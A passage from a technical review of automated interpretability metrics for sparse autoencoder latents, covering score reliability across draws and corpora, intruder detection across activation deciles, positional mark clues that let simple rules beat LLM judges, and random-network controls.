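| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

Dropping explanations removes the first two sources of variation, but the last two remain and are often larger. In the breakdown of variance for detection on Pythia, corpus and draw account for 80% and explainer and paraphrase for 19%. For simulation the split is 88% to 9%. Fuzzing is the exception, since rewording alone accounts for 29% of its variance on Pythia and 57% on Apertus. (These shares come from the appendix, and some percentages in the main text differ from them.)

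Some of this variation reflects real differences in a latent's behavior rather than measurement error. A latent may behave differently in computer code than in an encyclopedia, for example. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores are also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are fairly similar.

One latent received almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the evaluation passages, not the descriptions, cause such swings. But the average simulation score over all 239 Pythia latents also varied between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. Random differences between latents would nearly cancel out in an average over that many latents. Apertus had almost the same highs and lows in the same order, so something about each draw probably shifted all the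 scores together. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if latents keep their ranking. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another only about as much as expected by chance.

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, which is hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.77 with human intruder scores. If the errors in two scores are independent, the reliability of each is at least the square of their correlation. Fuzzing as Paulo and Belrose ran it should therefore have a reliability of at least about 0.6. This estimate accounts for errors from the explainer, the wording and probably the choice of passages, since all of these would lower the correlation with human scores. It does not account for errors from the choice of corpus, because both scores used the same one.

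The most likely explanation is that the two groups ran fuzzing differently. Van der Ben and colleagues got average fuzzing scores between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition they tested, where guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 for latents from Gemma 2 9B, and 0.51 when they paired latents with random explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues also used about 20 passages per latent, compared with 200 in the earlier work. With 20 passages, one changed answer can move a score by 0.05, and the standard deviation between latents in the repeated draws was only about 0.04 or 0.05. When latents differ so little, the ICC will be low however good the method is. The verdict therefore applies to fuzzing as van der Ben and colleagues ran it, and their results are a good reason to use more passages.

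Scores averaged over many latents are much steadier than scores for single latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with an explanation-based method similar to detection. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Based on that variation alone, a single run per SAE is enough to detect a difference of about 0.016. But the score could not reliably distinguish four closely related SAE designs, because retraining the same design with a new random seed changed the result too much. Unstable scores for single latents are a bigger problem when choosing which latents to study or steer with than when estimating the average quality of an SAE.

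Paulo and Belrose do not report a repeat run of intruder detection, so there is no ICC to compare with these. Chance variation in the trials should not be a serious problem for language-model judges. If it were the only source of error, the ICC would be about 0.97 with 100 trials per latent and a standard deviation of 25 points between latents. The high correlations between strong models suggest that changing the judge also has a limited effect on reliability.

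Other settings can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook first limited their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 16 tokens per answer. It found the intruder only 17% of the time on 20 control cases with a known pattern. With 512 tokens it reached 97%. Four wordings of the prompt gave between 85% and 97%. On the real latents, accuracy was 28% when the intruder came first in the list and 40% when it came last. Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring particular latents, but the bias still adds noise.

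The largest unknown is how the choice of corpus affects the scores. Paulo and Belrose took all their passages from the SAEs' training text, so their results don't show whether a latent that scores well there would also score well on Wikipedia or computer code.

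## What changing the examples shows about latents and about the test

An experimenter can vary either the real examples or the intruder in an intruder trial. Comparing strongly and weakly activating examples shows whether a latent keeps the same meaning as it fires less strongly. Changing the intruder shows what the judge relies on to find it.

### Strong and weak activations

Latents are easiest to recognise where they fire most strongly. In the human study, Paulo and Belrose found the intruder 78% of the time in the top deciles, against 64% overall. They report that accuracy can be up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest. They probably mean percentage points, because a relative gap of that size would put the bottom decile at 65%, above the overall average. Even for the weakest activations, both the human judges and Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 1,800 latents, did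 clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The most interpretable latents, those with an average score above 80%, stayed above 75% in every decile. This is partly because Paulo and Belrose grouped latents by average score, and a latent cannot average 80% over ten deciles if it scores low in many of them. But the other groups' scores dropped more sharply as activations got weaker. Weak activations seem to be more than noise, at least for the best latents.

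### An intruder from another decile

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. The judge then has to notice a difference between strong and weak activations of the same latent.

The expected result depends on the kind of latent. A yes-or-no latent with a single meaning might fire on any unit of measurement, with meaningless differences in strength. Its deciles would look alike, and the judge would be right 20% of the time. A graded latent might fire weakly on irritation and strongly on rage. Neighbouring deciles would be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. For graded latents, Paulo and Belrose also expected one mild passage among four intense ones to be about as easy to find as one intense passage among four mild ones.

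Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 latents. When four examples came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest, it found the intruder 51% of the time. In the reverse case, with a strong intruder among weak examples, it was right about 13% of the time, worse than chance. When the four examples came from a low decile, it essentially never beat chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

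Paulo and Belrose do not explain the 13%, but a simple model predicts a result below chance. Suppose a latent's strongest examples all share a pattern, while each of its weakest examples has the pattern with probability $p$ and otherwise resembles nothing else. Suppose also that an ideal judge picks at random from the passages that match no other, or from all five if there are none. With four strong examples and a weak intruder, the judge's accuracy is

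$$(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{5}p = 1 - 0.8p,$$

which equals 51% when $p \approx 0.61$. With four weak examples and a strong intruder, the strong passage usually has a match, so the judge rejects one of the weak passages instead. The judge can pick the intruder only if all four weak examples have the pattern or none of them do, and then only one time in five:

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left[p^4 + (1-p)^4\right] \approx 3\%.$$

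A real judge misses some matches, so this model predicts a result roughly between 3% and 20%. Under this model, a typical latent has a clear pattern at the top of its range and a diluted version at the bottom.

Latents could still be graded despite this asymmetry, because a judge looking for the passage that lacks the pattern has little reason to choose the most intense example of it. The results should be symmetric only if the judge is looking for any kind of difference.

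Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both yes-or-no and single-meaning, because the judge did far better than chance for many pairs of deciles. The average of 51% supports this only narrowly, and only after allowing for latents with no recognisable pattern. If the judge were perfect on some latents and guessing on the rest, it could be guessing on as many as 61% of all latents. That 61% would also include the latents with no recognisable pattern. In the human study, one latent in seven scored below 30%. If a similar share of the 3,700 are unreadable, at most about 47% can be yes-or-no latents with a single meaning, and fewer if the judge is less than perfect on the others.

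The assumption that a yes-or-no latent's examples look the same in every decile is harder to defend. A latent for units of measurement might fire most strongly in laboratory instructions and most weakly in novels. It would still have one meaning, but a judge could easily spot the passage from a novel among four sets of instructions. The experiment shows that strong and weak examples often look different, but the latent may still be responding to the same thing in both.

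Example embedding scoring finds smaller differences. For 700 latents, the AUROC for telling deciles apart reached only about 0.7, even for the largest gaps in strength. Paulo and Belrose had already reported a maximum of 0.70 in the July 2025 preprint, so fine-tuning the embedding model does not seem to have raised the maximum.

### Clues in the marks

A judge can also succeed by using clues in how the experimenter built the trial. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which Jedryszek and Crook published in August 2026, contains the most thorough check for such clues so far. They tested 141 latents from one layer of Boltz-1, the protein model. Proteins are chains built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid, and each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids with the protein's name and some notes from a protein database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 5,640 trials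 and found the intruder 34% of the time. Only 17 latents reached 50%, the level at which Jedryszek and Crook call a latent interpretable.

Each real example was centred on the latent's strongest activation, so its middle amino acid was always marked. Random marks on an intruder seldom land there, so picking the example with an unmarked centre would have been enough to reach the 80% mentioned earlier. If the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window, the centre would no longer identify the intruder.

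To remove the clue, Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's marks from another real example of the same latent. A rule based on mark positions then scored 20.4%, about the same as guessing. A smaller clue remained, because the copied marks could come from a different decile and differ in number from those on the other four examples. Claude was right 48% of the time when the intruder's number of marks stood out and 32% otherwise. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that this remaining clue added about three percentage points to Claude's overall accuracy.

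It is unclear whether the original test had the centring problem, because Paulo and Belrose do not say how they positioned their passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, inspected recent code for delphi, the library that contains their scorer, and found that it does not centre passages by default. An earlier change to the code had reversed the effect of the centring option, so older versions may have behaved differently. When Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, they knew that the intruder's marks were random, yet they scored below 30% on one latent in seven. Anyone using a clue as strong as the one in the protein experiment would have done far better on every latent, so either the clue was absent or they did not use it.

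Fuzzing has a similar weakness. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, covering 500 latents from GPT-2 small. In most of the activating passages, the strongest activation was at the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked, ignoring both the explanation and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages. The language models that originally scored the runs reached 0.838.

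Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code and guess which version of it had produced them. If the marks on non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9.

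A scorer could succeed by using such rules instead of the explanation, but the language models may not have done so. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 passages where the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked centre. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out that the scorers relied partly on the centre, and they tended to be more accurate on latents where counting marks worked better.

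Chen also derives a limit on what the marks can reveal. For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks,

$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big),$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating passages. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With identical distributions, no such rule can beat 0.5. Chen proposes drawing the marks for non-activating passages from the activating ones but did not build a test that way. Jedryszek and Crook's copied marks apply essentially the same idea to intruder detection.

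Such clues distort rankings less than absolute scores if they help equally with every latent. Using a commercial model called Jev, Chen compared simulation scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the randomly cut passages, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Passage length and the mix of examples also changed, so the clue may not account for the whole drop. The comparison did not show that the clue had distorted the ranking.

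### What the protein judge recognised

Jedryszek and Crook first had to make sure that low scores came from the latents. Claude had scored at chance on the control latents because of both the 16-token limit mentioned above and the code that read the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86% even with the short limit, because it tended to reply with just the number that the code expected. Without control latents known to be interpretable, the failure would have looked like evidence that none of the latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose's human scores serve as a similar check on their language-model judges.

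The 20 control latents each respond to one kind of amino acid, and the judge could recognise little beyond this kind of pattern. A rule that compares only the kinds of amino acid marked in the five examples scored 36.3% over all the trials, slightly better than Claude's 34.3%. It also gave a passing score to 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude. Of the 25 latents whose strong activations fell on one kind of amino acid at least half the time, 14 passed, compared with one of the 111 more varied latents.

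In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked amino acid happened to match that of the real examples. Claude's accuracy on these trials was 15.3%, compared with 34.6% on other trials for the same latents. Guessing would give 20%, with a standard error of about three points, so Claude did no better than chance. It apparently could not use the surrounding sequence to identify the intruder when the marked amino acids did not distinguish it.

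Some latents did depend on the surroundings. One fires on histidine, an amino acid, in a three-letter motif found in enzymes called kinases. It fired on 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data, but on only 0.3% of all histidines. Another fires on 98% of all tryptophans, wherever they occur. Both passed the intruder test, although the first responds to a specific context and the second to little more than a single letter. The test did not separate them because its trials don't measure whether the first latent stays silent on other histidines. The same weakness would let a judge mistake a units-of-measurement latent for one that fires on any numeral.

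Jedryszek and Crook recommend including intruders in which the marked amino acid is the same kind as in the real examples. In text, a matched intruder for the units latent might have a mark on "days" in the title of the sitcom "Happy Days", if the latent does not fire there. The hard negatives in delphi are a step in this direction, but they match the general meaning of a passage and need not contain the same word. Matched intruders cannot replace ordinary ones, because a latent that fires on every tryptophan has no matched intruders, and one that fires on nearly all of them has very few. The two kinds of trial measure different things, so it would make sense to report them separately.

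It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Jedryszek and Crook used one model, one layer and one main judge, with no human judges for comparison. They also chose latents from a particular range of firing frequencies after an earlier design had found no effect. Their prompt told Claude to begin with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid, which probably strengthened the bias. Claude is presumably much better at reading English than protein sequences, so it may make more use of context in text. Paulo and Belrose do not report how well a rule based only on the marked words would do on their trials, though that comparison would need no new human or language-model judgements.

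### Random networks

Latents that respond to a single word also matter because a network can produce them without any training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 latents from each SAE.

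In many settings, fuzzing and detection gave similar scores for trained and random networks, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to about chance. A random network still gives the same token the same input vector each time, and an SAE can apparently recover enough of that regularity to produce latents that are easy to explain.

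The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

written here in bits, where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "days" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight units of measurement has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The explanation-based scores mostly missed this difference. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation.

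Randomising the SAE instead of the network gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values, and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Nobody appears to have published the random-network control for intruder detection. Many latents from a random network would probably score high, because four passages with the same marked word make the fifth easy to spot. The protein results are consistent with this. Jedryszek and Crook's single-amino-acid latents scored 97%, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a protein model with shuffled weights still produced hundreds of latents for particular amino acids.

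Such a result would be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's definition of interpretability, since people can recognise a latent that fires on one word. But it would mean that a high intruder score cannot show that the network learned anything. The outcome could be different for models as small as SmolLM2 135M, because Heap and colleagues found the clearest differences in small models. Pythia 160M would be a convenient model for checking this, since Paulo and Belrose have already scored latents from the trained version and its weights from before training are public.
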